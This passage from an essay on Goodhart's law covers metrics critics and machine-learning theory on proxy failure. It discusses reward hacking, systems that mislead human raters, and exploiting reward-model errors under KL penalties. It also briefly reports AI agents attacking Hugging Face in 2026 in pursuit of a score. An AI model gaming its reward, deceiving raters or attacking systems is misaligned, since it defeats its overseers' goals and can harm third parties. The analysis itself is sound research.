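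The two problems often occur together. *Notes on Targeting* (2023) describes hospitals with a target for waiting times in the emergency department. Some keep patients in ambulances, where the clock hasn't started, so the patients wait just as long but the recorded times are shorter. Recording the whole wait would solve that problem, but a short wait would still be only a sign of what matters, the patient's wellbeing, which is much harder to measure. The essay concludes that targets for such intermediate quantities have a poor track record, though hospitals should still collect the figures and look into bad ones.

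Goodhart's own view also seems broader than the one Davies attributes to him, because it includes authorities that ignore it when others manipulate the figures. That could happen as easily with an inflation target as with a monetary target.

### The people who are measured

The best defence of Strathern is that she was describing a different but real effect, which is that people react to being measured. Air does not respond to a thermometer, and a virus does not respond to case counts. "People, unlike beams, do not simply lie there when they are being measured", as Wolf put it, least of all when the result affects their future.

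Strathern made the point without mentioning Goodhart in a letter to *The Times Higher Education Supplement*. The letter called a proposal for "useful indicators" of progress in teaching and research naive, because such procedures "themselves generate activities". Universities would pour resources into performing well on the indicators, under administrators whose work was neither teaching nor research. This does harm even if every indicator stays accurate. The effort resembles what borrowers waste in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, but it also creates lasting jobs and departments.

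Twenty years later, Strathern (2017), in *Comment on Fochler and de Rijcke's "Implicated in the indicator game?"*, picked up a colleague's observation that young researchers gradually come to "embody indicators" by auditing themselves. British assessors had begun to ask for evidence of "impact" outside the discipline. Using new findings in teaching or to enlighten colleagues did not count, and universities were rushing to set up advisers who could help researchers demonstrate impact that did. She repeated a story that the main public funder of social science was overwhelmed by the high quality of the impact reports it received. If the story is true, impact reports had become a poor way to tell good research from the rest, much as the 2.1 had become a poor way to tell students apart.

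Strathern did not think the effect was all bad. She admired a research group that had tried to change the system, adapt to it and ignore it all at once, and said such a mature response would have been unimaginable thirty years earlier.

Davies could accept all of this. He says that gaming is a much wider phenomenon than Goodhart's law, and he prefers to leave units alone partly because of what close measurement does to them. Strathern's most quoted sentence also leaves out her point, because it concerns only what happens to the measure. Campbell's law is a better summary of her article because it includes the damage that indicators do to the process they are supposed to track.

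### The sentence in machine learning

The short version appeals to people who build AI systems because training literally turns a measure into a target, while Goodhart's phrase "control purposes" makes people think of central banks. In *On consequences of Goodhart's law*, a post on a statistics blog, Charpentier (2022) uses the short version to explain the dangers of algorithmic decisions and the difficulty of interpreting COVID-19 data. He credits Strathern with the wording but writes "goal" instead of "target", perhaps because he first wrote the post in French. The slip is unhelpful in a field that needs to keep the goal separate from the proxy, though it fits Hoskin's point about confusing what people measure with what they ought to want.

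More technical papers, including Hennessy and Goodhart's and Manheim and Garrabrant's, start from the older idea of a relationship that collapses. A model of how a proxy fails needs a term for the goal, and Strathern's sentence has none.

Taken literally, Strathern's sentence would also apply to training that works. If designers want a program that wins at chess and reward it for winning, its win rate remains a good measure of what they wanted, however hard they train it. The boat in the racing game went wrong because it was rewarded for points, which were only a stand-in for racing well. Davies would advise rewarding the goal itself, which is possible in chess and in a boat race. It is seldom possible for a chatbot, because nobody can directly observe whether an answer helped the person who asked. Designers have to use ratings instead, and a system can earn good ratings by misleading the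 rater, as the claw did when it only appeared to hold the ball.

Strathern's neglected argument may fit machine learning better than her sentence does. An audit changes a university slowly, through budgets and careers, whereas training changes a model directly after each round of scoring, so the assessment helps to shape the model. The score becomes unreliable, and the habits it encouraged also stay in the model and may appear in work that nobody is scoring.

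There seems to be no record of Strathern commenting on AI or on how machine-learning researchers have used her sentence. Her 2017 piece mentions neither AI nor Goodhart. In it, she wrote that she had always regarded her retirement in 2008 as disqualifying her from intervening further in the debate about audit.

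## Jerry Muller and the essays data scientists wrote about metrics

Strathern had left the debate about audit before it reached a wide readership. In 2018 the historian Jerry Muller, in *The Tyranny of Metrics*, made a similar case about schools, hospitals, police forces, armies and companies. Data scientists soon made much the same criticism of machine learning. The researchers Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and David Manheim hoped better technique could prevent much of the harm. These writers disagree mainly about how far a better measure can replace human judgement.

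### Metric fixation

Muller became interested in metrics while chairing the history department at the Catholic University of America. In an account of the book for Rorotoko, he recalls spending more and more of his time answering requests for statistics. The university hired data specialists to process the answers, and nobody read much of what they produced.

He calls the outlook behind this "metric fixation" and breaks it into three beliefs:

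- Standardised numbers can and should replace judgement that people have built up through experience.
- Publishing the numbers ensures that institutions do their job.
- The best way to motivate people is to reward or punish them according to their numbers, through either pay or reputation.

Metric fixation means holding on to these beliefs even when they keep producing bad results. Muller does not oppose measurement itself. In an article adapted from the book, Muller (2018) approves of a police department using crime reports to decide where to send patrol cars, which he calls diagnosis. If the department promotes officers based on the same reports, some officers will stop recording crimes or downgrade them to misdemeanours.

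Muller objects to replacing judgement with numbers because a number leaves out the circumstances that explain it and looks more certain than it is. He also notes that "accountable" can mean responsible or capable of being counted, and thinks advocates of accountability shift from one meaning to the other, much as Hoskin thought they confused "is" with "ought". Mentoring and cooperation matter in most organisations, and a good manager can assess them, but not with a standard measure.

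Muller objects to tying pay to measures partly because people cheat and partly because they neglect whatever nobody measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom derived the second point in a formal model, but Muller goes further. He thinks pay for measured performance is rarely effective even in firms that exist only to make a profit, whereas in their model a bonus works well if the measure covers everything that matters. He also thinks individual rewards weaken people's sense of common purpose, which their model leaves out.

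Muller states Goodhart's law as "Any measure used for control is unreliable", then rephrases it to say that people will game anything that can be measured and rewarded. The second version makes the law entirely about gaming, although nobody was gaming a target when the British money figures went wrong in 1973.

The book traces the practice back to 1862, when the British politician Robert Lowe proposed "payment by results" for schools. An inspector would test every pupil once a year in English and arithmetic, and the school would lose a small sum for each pupil who failed or stayed away. Matthew Arnold, a poet, critic and school inspector, warned that schools for the poor would lose the most money. He found pupils who had memorised many facts but could not understand serious prose or poetry. Arnold had complained about cramming before the scheme began, so the scheme probably made the problem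 worse rather than creating it.

In a modern example about innovation, from an essay republished by an LSE blog, Muller points out that the intelligence analysts who found Osama bin Laden would have scored zero every month until they succeeded. This is a fair point against monthly targets. However, analysts who were never going to find him would also have scored zero, so their superiors needed some other way to decide whether to keep paying them.

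It is harder to establish how widespread metric fixation has become. Muller invites readers to look up "metrics" in Google's Ngram, which tracks how often words appear in books. Kip Sullivan, who reviewed the book for a health-policy blog, did so and confirmed that the word became much more common after about 1985. That is good evidence that the word became fashionable, but weak evidence that organisations rely more on numbers than they used to, or that this has harmed them.

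### The surgeons

Muller uses heart surgery as an example in several places. After New York State began publishing individual surgeons' success rates, mortality rates for heart surgery fell. In *Stop metrics mania*, an undated interview with the software company SAP, he says they fell because surgeons became less willing to treat high-risk patients.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a surgeon sees 100 patients a year. Ninety of them have a 2% risk of dying if they have an operation. The other 10 have a 20% risk of dying with the operation and a 60% risk without it.

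| | Operates on everyone | Refuses the 10 riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths after surgery | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Published death rate | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Deaths among refused patients | none | 6.0 |
| All deaths | 3.8 | 7.8 |

The surgeon's published death rate falls by nearly half, while the number of deaths doubles. Muller calls this practice "creaming". He also reports that where authorities penalise hospitals for deaths within thirty days of surgery, staff sometimes keep patients alive for thirty-one days.

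The death rate would also fall if surgeons had improved, or if the worst ones had stopped operating. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the patients whom surgeons turned away. Muller writes that numerous studies have found that some surgeons refuse complex cases when their ratings or pay depend on success rates. So the behaviour is real, but we cannot tell from this whether publication caused more deaths than it prevented.

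A state could also adjust the figures for how ill each surgeon's patients are. In the example, a surgeon who operates on everyone has 3.8 deaths against an expected 3.8, and one who refuses the riskiest patients has 1.8 against an expected 1.8, so refusing patients doesn't improve a surgeon's adjusted result. But the formula has to estimate risk accurately. If it puts the risk for the ten sickest patients at 10% instead of 20%, the surgeon who accepts them has 3.8 deaths against an expected 2.8, and looks over a third worse than average. Surgeons know things about their patients that a formula leaves out, so better design reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

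### When Muller would use metrics, and his view of algorithms

The book ends with a ten-point checklist, which the education writer David Didau sets out, with his own comments for schools, in Learning Spy's *A measurement checklist* (2018). Much of it is about whether to measure at all, given how useful the information is, what it costs to collect, and why somebody is asking for it. Other points concern who will see the numbers, what they will do with them, and whether the people being measured helped develop the measures. Another is that even the best measures are open to corruption.

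Didau sums up the advice as using metrics where stakes are low and trust is high. This condition is hard to meet, because people often ask for figures precisely when they don't trust an institution. A patient choosing a heart surgeon, for example, has a good reason to want the death rates. Muller recognises part of the difficulty in *Episode 131* of the podcast Unsiloed, where he says that standardised metrics reduce some kinds of prejudice, and that the trouble comes from combining them with rewards, punishments and publicity.

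Muller has said less about algorithms. When the SAP interviewer mentioned AI that diagnoses skin cancer from photographs more accurately than experienced dermatologists, he called it useful. He thinks AI is best at finding measurable signs that experts overlook or that no single doctor sees often enough to learn. This fits his distinction between diagnosis and reward, and being judged by a computer doesn't change how a mole looks.

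But he also said that algorithms cannot provide vision or ideas, because metrics can only quantify what already exists. That is a reasonable objection to a program that scores things. It is much less convincing about systems that act, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 made plans nobody had given them. They better illustrate his other complaint, because they pursued a score at the expense of its purpose.

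### Thomas and Uminsky's cases

In a blog post, *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, Rachel Thomas (2019) argued that most current AI works by optimising metrics and therefore makes every known risk of metrics worse. She and David Uminsky, a colleague at the University of San Francisco, expanded the post into a preprint, *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020), which adds earlier academic work and a set of remedies. A journal article followed under the same title (Thomas and Uminsky, 2022). The preprint's references do not include Muller, although it uses two of his examples, English hospital waiting times and the bank Wells Fargo.

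They mainly argue that training makes a measure the target by definition, so Strathern's wording applies directly. They distinguish this from reward hacking, which they see as part of an algorithm's internal behaviour, and are more interested in systems that combine people and algorithms.

They also connect business metrics with the mathematical definition of a metric, a rule for the distance between two points. This adds little to the argument. A mathematical metric has to be the same in both directions, which many error measures used in machine learning are not, and hours of video watched is not a distance.

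Their cases go wrong in different ways. The clearest comes from a 2017 paper by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer. They looked for signs in medical records that predicted a stroke, and found that accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the best predictors. The records showed who had been diagnosed with a stroke, which depends on who goes to the doctor. Suppose two groups have the same 1% risk, but doctors diagnose 90% of strokes in one group and 60% in the other. The records then show rates of 0.9% and 0.6%, and a model trained on them will rate the first group as 50% riskier. Diagnoses were a poor proxy for strokes from the start, so this was not a case of a regularity collapsing under pressure.

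Google announced in 2012 that it would treat longer viewing on YouTube as a sign that people were happier with what they found. Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, argues that this gave conspiracy theories an advantage, because people who believe that other media are lying keep watching YouTube. But to show that the algorithm changed anyone's views, researchers would need to know what the same people would have watched without it.

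Chaslot also collected 84,695 videos in one week of April 2019. One, from the Russian state broadcaster RT, was about Robert Mueller's report on Russian interference in the 2016 American election, and YouTube recommended it from an unusually large number of channels. Thomas wrote that this "strongly suggests" that RT had gamed the algorithm. But the video had only about 55,000 views, and an outlier can have other causes, such as a shortage of videos on a topic in the news that week.

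The teachers' case is about cheating and only loosely about AI. American school districts judged teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores, and teachers and principals in several states altered pupils' answers. This can harm the honest teacher who takes over the class. Suppose a class's true score is 42, and two successive teachers each raise it by 8 points. The first also alters answers to add 10 points, so the reported score is 60. Under the second, who doesn't cheat, the class scores 58, and the teacher appears to have lowered its score by 2 points.

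| | Real scores, start and end | Recorded scores, start and end | Recorded gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher who cheats | 42 to 50 | 42 to 60 | 18 |
| Honest teacher next year | 50 to 58 | 60 to 58 | −2 |

Thomas and Uminsky cite a 2012 Washington Post report about a district that dismissed a teacher whom evaluators had praised as creative and motivating. They describe such teachers as fired by an algorithm, but people decided to use the scores to dismiss them. Machine learning adds nothing to this problem, which a school inspector in Arnold's day would have recognised. The case extends Hennessy and Goodhart's model, in which a person who lies raises only their own prediction, because here one person's lie lowers somebody else's score.

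The essay-grading case has the strongest evidence, because researchers could compare two marks for the same essay. At least 22 American states used software to grade essays. It graded mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling, and gave high marks to computer-generated nonsense full of sophisticated words. In a study for the testing organisation ETS, Chaitanya Ramineni and David Williamson found that the software gave essays by students from mainland China higher marks than expert readers did. This gap is solid evidence that the software measured the wrong things. Thomas and Uminsky suggest that the students may have memorised passages, but that explanation is a guess.

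They also draw on a 2006 study of English hospitals by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood. According to official figures, hospitals saw 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had waited less than that. Some hospitals cancelled planned operations so that staff could work in the emergency department. Others put patients on stretchers in corridors and counted the stretchers as beds. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but the gap of 21 percentage points is large.

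### What a set of metrics can fix

Thomas and Uminsky propose three remedies: use several metrics, combine them with qualitative accounts, and involve the people affected. Thomas observes that most teachers could have predicted what would happen if schools judged them mainly by test scores. To assess diversity in technology companies, for example, she would look at promotion and retention as well as hiring, and listen to the employees.

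Muller had already objected to adding measures. He argued that organisations that discover the faults of one metric usually add others, and that this "cascade of data" becomes less useful and takes more time to collect. On the podcast he repeated that the more metrics there are, the more time people spend "measuring as opposed to doing". This objection is stronger in a hospital, where nurses have to fill in the forms, than at a video site that already records every click.

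Thomas and Uminsky also advise against combining metrics into a single score, which concedes most of Muller's point. If hiring rises while retention falls, somebody has to use judgement to decide whether the company is doing better. Their example of a good set of measures comes from the law firm Clifford Chance, which replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, including integrity, mentoring and quality of work. Assessing a colleague's integrity requires the kind of judgement Muller wants to keep.

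The remedy also has a technical problem that the organisations Muller describes do not face. A company can discuss seven figures separately, but ordinary training needs a single number to improve, so the designer has to combine the seven into a weighted sum, which is another proxy. People can keep the figures separate only later, when they decide whether to release a model. Thomas and Uminsky's advice therefore helps the people who supervise a system but does not remove the single target from its training.

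They describe their framework as evidence-based, but nearly all the evidence is about the harm metrics cause. They quote a management article saying that several metrics are harder to game than one, and that the law firm Clifford Chance adopted seven criteria. They do not report whether the firm's lawyers behaved differently afterwards.

### Sohl-Dickstein's strong version

In a 2022 essay, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that institutions could borrow remedies for overfitting, machine learning's well-studied version of the problem Goodhart's law describes.

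A model learns from a training set of examples, which stands in for the cases the designer cares about. At first, its performance on both improves. With more training, it starts to fit accidental features of the training set, and its performance on new cases stops improving and then, very often, gets worse. Sohl-Dickstein calls this decline the strong version of Goodhart's law, meaning that optimising a proxy effectively enough makes results on the goal worse, possibly much worse than if nobody had optimised at all.

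Random error in a measure cannot produce this result alone. In the earlier example of the employer hiring by exam results, the top scorer is less able than the score suggests but still the best bet. Sohl-Dickstein similarly notes that selecting on a noisy measure explains a growing gap between proxy and goal, but not why the goal gets worse. Something else has to push the goal down, such as the competition for resources in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Even in that model, maximising the proxy sometimes leaves people better off than at the start, so the strong version is only a tendency.

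His own demonstration also shows its limits. He fitted three models to the same ten points on a graph. The one with 4 adjustable numbers was too simple to hit every point but followed the general shape. The one with 10 hit them all only by swinging wildly in between, so its predictions for new points were very bad. The one with 10,000 hit them all and stayed smooth. Adding adjustable numbers first made the predictions worse and then better, which is one reason very large models work.

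He lists several remedies and suggests social equivalents. For penalties that keep a model's parameters small, which also limit gaming in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, he suggests a court fee that rises with the square of the number of lawsuits an organisation files. For random noise, he suggests surprise quizzes, or a lottery for university places weighted by applicants' rank. He warns that some of these ideas may be bad.

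### Testing early stopping in a school

Sohl-Dickstein considers early stopping the most effective tool against catastrophic overfitting. The designer holds back some examples, checks the model on them as it trains, and stops training when its performance on them starts to fall. Early stopping seems natural to try in school test preparation.

Suppose a school district adds two hours of weekly practice for the state test every year. Each weekly hour raises the state score by 4 points. Practice also improves pupils' broader skills at first, but increasingly takes time from everything else. Let broader skills equal 50 + 2h − h²/4, where h is the weekly hours of practice.

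| Hours of practice | State test score | Broader skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 58 | 53 |
| 4 | 66 | 54 |
| 6 | 74 | 53 |
| 8 | 82 | 50 |
| 10 | 90 | 45 |

The district should stop at 4 hours. To find that point, it gives a random sample of 400 pupils a separate test of broader skills each year, with no reward attached to the result. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two years' averages has a standard error of about 0.7. The fall from 54 to 53 could easily be chance, so the district may carry on to 8 hours, by which time all the gains in broader skills have gone. Testing 10,000 pupils would show the first fall clearly.

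Other problems would remain even with a larger sample. A designer can check a model every few minutes and go back to a saved copy from before it got worse. The district gets results only once a year, and by then it cannot undo the teaching pupils received. The second test also has to stay free of consequences. If the state starts ranking districts by it, teachers will prepare pupils for that test too.

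The largest difference is who decides when to stop. In machine learning, the person who trains the model also wants it to work on new cases. A head teacher whose job depends on the state test loses 8 points by stopping at 4 hours instead of 6, and may have no reason to care about the second test. Early stopping would then need someone with authority over the school who wants pupils to learn and is not under the same pressure.

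Surprise quizzes do better on this count, because a single teacher can introduce them and they make cramming less worthwhile, but they don't stop staff from altering the answers. The borrowed remedies generally seem to suit failures caused by searching too hard, and to help less when the people involved want different things. Sohl-Dickstein warns against copying one remedy that works well in machine learning, making models more powerful, because the equivalent for institutions would make them better at pursuing the wrong goals.

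### Manheim's design steps

David Manheim treats metrics as an engineering problem in a 2023 article in *Patterns*, which had published Thomas and Uminsky the year before. He cites them and Muller, and agrees that some things are better left unmeasured. But he thinks many failures are predictable enough to design around.

Manheim traces failures to four causes: people use whatever data are easy to get, rely on imperfect correlations, reward something that does not cause the result they want, or have not agreed on the goal. He writes that Goodhart and Campbell both assumed a goal that people understood, but that schools are supposed to produce good workers, curious minds and informed citizens, and these aims can conflict. The school district could not use early stopping if it could not agree on what "broader skills" meant.

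His process has six steps:

1. Understand the system, including what causes what and who is affected.
2. Identify the immediate and longer-term goals.
3. Decide which properties matter most in this case, such as cost, speed, simplicity, fairness, trust and resistance to corruption.
4. List possible measures, and what each of them misses.
5. Plan how to use them, and imagine in advance how people will game them.
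6. Set a date for reviewing them.

In one of his examples, a teacher notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and decides to base part of the grade on the number of questions each pupil asks. At the first step, the teacher should consider whether asking questions causes learning or whether interested pupils do more of both. At the fifth, the teacher should foresee pupils asking pointless questions. The teacher might then grade the quality of the questions instead, which requires judgement, or drop the idea.

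Manheim also explains what the standard defences against gaming cost.

| Defence | How it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Several different measures | People have to game all of them | More data to collect and less clarity about priorities |
| A secret measure | People can only aim at the goal as they understand it | Little feedback, and people work out the measure over time |
| Choosing the measure afterwards | Evaluators can ignore whatever people gamed | Evaluators can abuse their discretion |
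| Random weights | Gaming any one part pays less | People may find it unfair and lose motivation |
| A fixed standard instead of a maximum | Going to extremes gains nothing | People may stop trying once they reach it |

Using several measures does not help if people can exploit them all in the same way. Testing pupils in more subjects, for example, does not stop people from altering answers. Fixed standards can backfire too. When regulators limited the hours that airline crews could work, airlines began scheduling crews close to the limit, and some crews may now work longer than before.

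Manheim says that poorly designed metrics will also be exploited in machine learning, but not all of his defences transfer. Keeping the rule secret stops a person from planning around it. A system in training receives a score after every attempt, so it can learn what raises the score without seeing the rule. Randomness has a similar weakness. If the designer tosses a coin to decide whether to score each answer for accuracy or politeness, a system that maximises its average score will behave as if the rule were half accuracy and half politeness. A person might worry about how the coin will land. Fixed standards probably transfer best. Thomas and Uminsky mention a related idea, the "quantilizer", which picks at random among good actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, and so gives up some performance.

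Manheim's article also poses a problem for Muller's distinction between diagnosis and reward. England introduced a phonics check for six-year-olds to find children at risk of falling behind in reading, but officials soon used it to judge teachers and schools. A measure introduced for diagnosis may therefore end up being used for other purposes, particularly if it is cheap and available for every school. Manheim's advice to use measures for feedback instead of rewards has the same weakness.

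Manheim bases his judgements about which defence helps with which problem mostly on reasoning, not tests. He does cite research by the economist Imran Rasul and co-authors, who found that civil servants work more effectively when they have more autonomy. This supports Muller's view better than another story about gaming would, because it concerns how well organisations perform when their staff have more or less freedom.

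### Replies from economists and others

Muller calls his case studies "suggestive rather than definitive". They include successful uses of metrics as well as failures, but because he chose the cases, they can show how metrics fail but not how often. Several, including those on surgeons and hospitals, have independent support, but his largest claim has much less. He notes economists' finding that recent growth in American productivity, beyond what extra labour and capital explain, came only from industries producing information technology, and asks how far metrics contributed to stagnation elsewhere. He offers no estimate, and many other things could explain the pattern.

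Economists who reviewed Muller's book seem to have liked it. Its publisher quotes Tim Harford of the Financial Times, who thought Muller crisply explains a problem that many people already sensed. The book's front matter quotes another economist, Pierre Lemieux, who called it "full of insights" in the magazine *Regulation*. Publishers select praise, so these quotations are weak evidence of how economists in general received the book. Gene Callahan's review, also titled *The Tyranny of Metrics*, places metric fixation in an older argument about rationalism, by which he means trying to replace experience with technique.

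Readers of Muller's essay on the LSE blog were more critical. One thought he was really arguing against bad, short-term metrics. Another replied that people in bureaucracies game unwritten criteria too, including a manager's personal preferences. Critics of metrics need above all to compare these two kinds of gaming, because an organisation that drops its metrics goes back to judgement and whatever favouritism came with it. A third had seen an organisation design its metrics expecting staff to game them, so that the gaming produced the result it wanted. Björkegren and colleagues took a similar approach in Kenya when they built people's expected responses into their payment rule.

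Economists do not seem to have replied directly to Thomas and Uminsky or to Sohl-Dickstein. Sohl-Dickstein had invited researchers to build mathematical links between overfitting and economics, and called the subject a goldmine. Hennessy and Goodhart built one such link the following year, but their reference list does not include his essay.

Criticism of metrics has since extended to AI oversight. *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* (2026), in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that benchmarks fail to capture how models "perform for the test", and that regulators should govern through inquiry instead. Muller would probably approve, but inquiry takes a lot of work, as METR's investigators found after the attack on Hugging Face.

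## What machine-learning theory takes from economics

Muller and his critics treated Goodhart's law as an observation about institutions, while several computer scientists have tried to prove when it holds. Nearly all cite Goodhart or Strathern early in their papers, but they build their proofs from probability theory and geometry. They take the law's name, some history and a few facts about markets from economics.

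### Errors with thin and heavy tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from the equation that Manheim and Garrabrant used for the regressional kind of failure:

M = G + ξ

The measure M differs from the goal G by an error ξ that does not depend on the goal. Optimising means keeping only the options with the highest M. Manheim and Garrabrant assumed normal, bell-shaped errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that what happens to G as the selection gets stricter depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

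Suppose half of a firm's applicants are good, with a true quality of 1, and half are poor, with a quality of 0. Each applicant's exam score is their quality plus an error. In one version, the errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 0.87. In the other, they have a heavy tail, with every error at least 1 and a 1/x³ chance of exceeding any larger number x. This gives the same standard deviation. Across all applicants, the correlation between score and quality is 0.5 in both versions.

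| Applicants hired | Share who are good, normal errors | Share who are good, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 72% | 88% |
| Top 10% | 90% | 78% |
| Top 1% | 97% | 65% |
| Top 0.1% | 99% | 57% |

A choosier firm hires better people if errors in applicants' scores are normally distributed, but worse people if the errors are heavy-tailed. To score 10, a good applicant needs an error of 9 and a poor one needs an error of 10. Under the heavy tail, the chances of errors at least that large are 1 in 729 and 1 in 1,000, so a score of 10 is weak evidence of quality. Under the normal distribution, an error of at least 9 is more than 300,000 times as likely as one of at least 10.

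Among top scorers, a higher score can even suggest a worse applicant. In the heavy-tailed version, the good applicants who score at least 5 average 7 and the poor ones 7.5, because a poor applicant needs a larger error to reach 5, and larger errors overshoot by more. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this negative correlation among the top scorers the strong Goodhart's law. In their weak Goodhart's law, the correlation falls to zero, so further selection is useless rather than harmful. This happens, for example, when the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, whose tail is thinner than the one in the table.

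The goal can have a heavy tail too. If its tail is heavier than the error's, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers approaches 1, and stricter selection keeps improving the results. An investor choosing among start-ups might be in this position if a few are worth a thousand times more than the rest and the investor's errors are modest by comparison.

From the heavy-tailed case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb. If the measure and the goal have an overall correlation of ρ, it may be counter-productive to select a smaller fraction than

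√(1/ρ² − 1)

Under this rule, a correlation of 0.9 justifies selecting about the top half, and a correlation of 0.99 the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, and few measures in education or hiring come close to that. But the rule is far too strict when errors are normally distributed. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own approximation, a measure with normal errors and a correlation of 0.99 stays informative until the selected fraction is about two in a hundred billion. So one has to know which kind of tail the errors have, and a sample contains few of the extreme cases that would settle it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave this as an open problem.

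Their worst case drops the assumption that the errors are independent of the goal. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance whatever the goal's value, but its tail is thickest where the goal's value is lowest. Stricter selection then picks out the worst options, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

### When the error depends on the goal

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependence more systematically. Let the goal and the error both be normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high cutoff, each extra point on the cutoff adds about

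(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

points to the average goal of those selected. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, this is 0.8 if goal and error are unrelated. If examiners are generous to weak candidates (c = −0.2), it rises to 0.94, because a weak candidate's high score had help and a strong candidate's did not. If they are generous to strong candidates (c = 0.25), it falls to 0.71. The goal keeps improving in all three cases, though the correlation among those selected goes to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign Goodhart's law. It means that a vanishing correlation, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used as the sign of trouble, need not be one.

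In their other example, the error has a heavy tail, and large errors go with low values of the goal. As the cutoff for selection rises, the expected goal among those selected falls towards zero, its minimum. They report that it falls faster when the tail is lighter, which seems to reverse the earlier result. The average goal is 1 before selection. At a cutoff of 100, it is about 0.0001 with one tail and 0.00000001 with a lighter one.

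But one candidate in 10,000 passes the first cutoff, compared with one in 100 million for the second. By their formulas, the expected value of the goal in this example roughly equals the fraction selected, whatever the tail. The reversal comes from comparing numerically equal cutoffs, and it disappears when the same fraction passes.

*On the strength of goodhart's law*, a workshop paper by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, examines the causes of errors rather than their size. It distinguishes three causal structures in which a model that ignores causes ends up misaligned with the goal. One is a hidden common cause, as in Steele's example, where marriages lead to both ring sales and births.

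### Heavy tails in training language models

Companies often train language models with a reward model, a program trained on human ratings to score answers. To stop the language model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, they subtract a penalty from the score for departing from the original model's behaviour. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which is large when the language model often gives answers that the original model would almost never give.

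Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this penalty may fail if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, as in the hiring example. The language model could give its usual answers 99% of the time and answers with errors above 1,000 the other 1%. This would raise its average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. If the errors were above a million, one such answer in 100,000 would be enough for the same gain, and the KL divergence would fall to 0.0003. Nearly all the model's answers would be the same as before, and so no better.

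If the chance of an error above t fell exponentially instead, the same two strategies would each raise the reward by about 10 with a KL divergence of about 10, so cheating less often would no longer reduce the divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are thin-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit. They accept that errors in practice are probably not independent.

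The theorem shows that a bad solution exists, not that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a simple KL penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence. They also examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly thin-tailed. They searched for answers that one of the models overrated and found none worth exploiting. Using the best of them 1% of the time would have raised the reward by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13. But these were small and medium-sized models from 2024, and Kwa and colleagues warn that future rewards may have heavier tails.

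### Training that runs into a wall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), makes an argument that does not depend on random errors. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. The paper describes the program's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. Each possible way of behaving is a point, and together the points form a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and training moves the point as far as it can go in that direction.

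A simplified version of the boat game shows what can go wrong. The designers want progress along the course, x. The score is x + y/2, where y is the number of bonus items collected. There are only 6 items, and time is limited, so x + y/3 cannot exceed 3.5.

| Stage of training | Progress (x) | Bonus items (y) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time runs out | 3 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| Highest score | 1.5 | 6 | 4.5 |

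At first, training raises progress and bonus items together, because both raise the score. Once the boat has no time to spare, it can score more only by giving up progress for items. The angle between the true direction and the proxy stays at about 27 degrees throughout, but the time limit makes this small difference harmful. Limited resources have the same effect in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

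In 19.3% of their experiments in small artificial environments such as grid mazes, Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward first rose and then fell as training on the proxy got stronger. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with a second, random one, so the figure applies to those mixtures and is not an estimate for commercial systems.

They also derived a rule for when to stop training. The designer estimates the largest angle, θ, by which the proxy could be wrong, and stops when the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below sin θ times the fastest possible rate. In the boat example, sin θ is 0.45. The proxy rises at the full rate until the time runs out and would then rise at only 0.14 of that rate, so the rule stops the boat at its best point. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average,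 depending on the environment. It fails if θ is set too low, much as the correction in Hennessy and Goodhart's model of manipulated predictions fails if c is wrong.

### What the theorists cite

All of these papers use Goodhart's law as a label for a problem that machine learning already had. Karwowski and colleagues quote the 1975 wording but date the law to 1984, the year of the reprint. They add the popular version without crediting Strathern or Hoskin. Kwa and colleagues credit Strathern and use her sentence to explain the name of their phenomenon. Majka and El-Mhamdi open with Goodhart, Hoskin and Strathern, giving more of the law's history than usual. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites Goodhart and Strathern for the definition, then argues that scores on a public benchmark mean less once developers train for it.

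Machine-learning theorists make very little use of Hennessy and Goodhart, the economists whose work is closest to theirs. Karwowski and colleagues give the 2023 paper one sentence in their survey of related work, describing it as an analysis of models that evaluate an agent's actions and adding that "unlike them" they study reinforcement learning. Their assumptions and proofs don't depend on it. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite the 2020 working paper twice, in their survey and in closing, as a study of the adversarial behaviour that they had left out. They mention Lucas only as the critic whom Hennessy and Goodhart were trying to answer.

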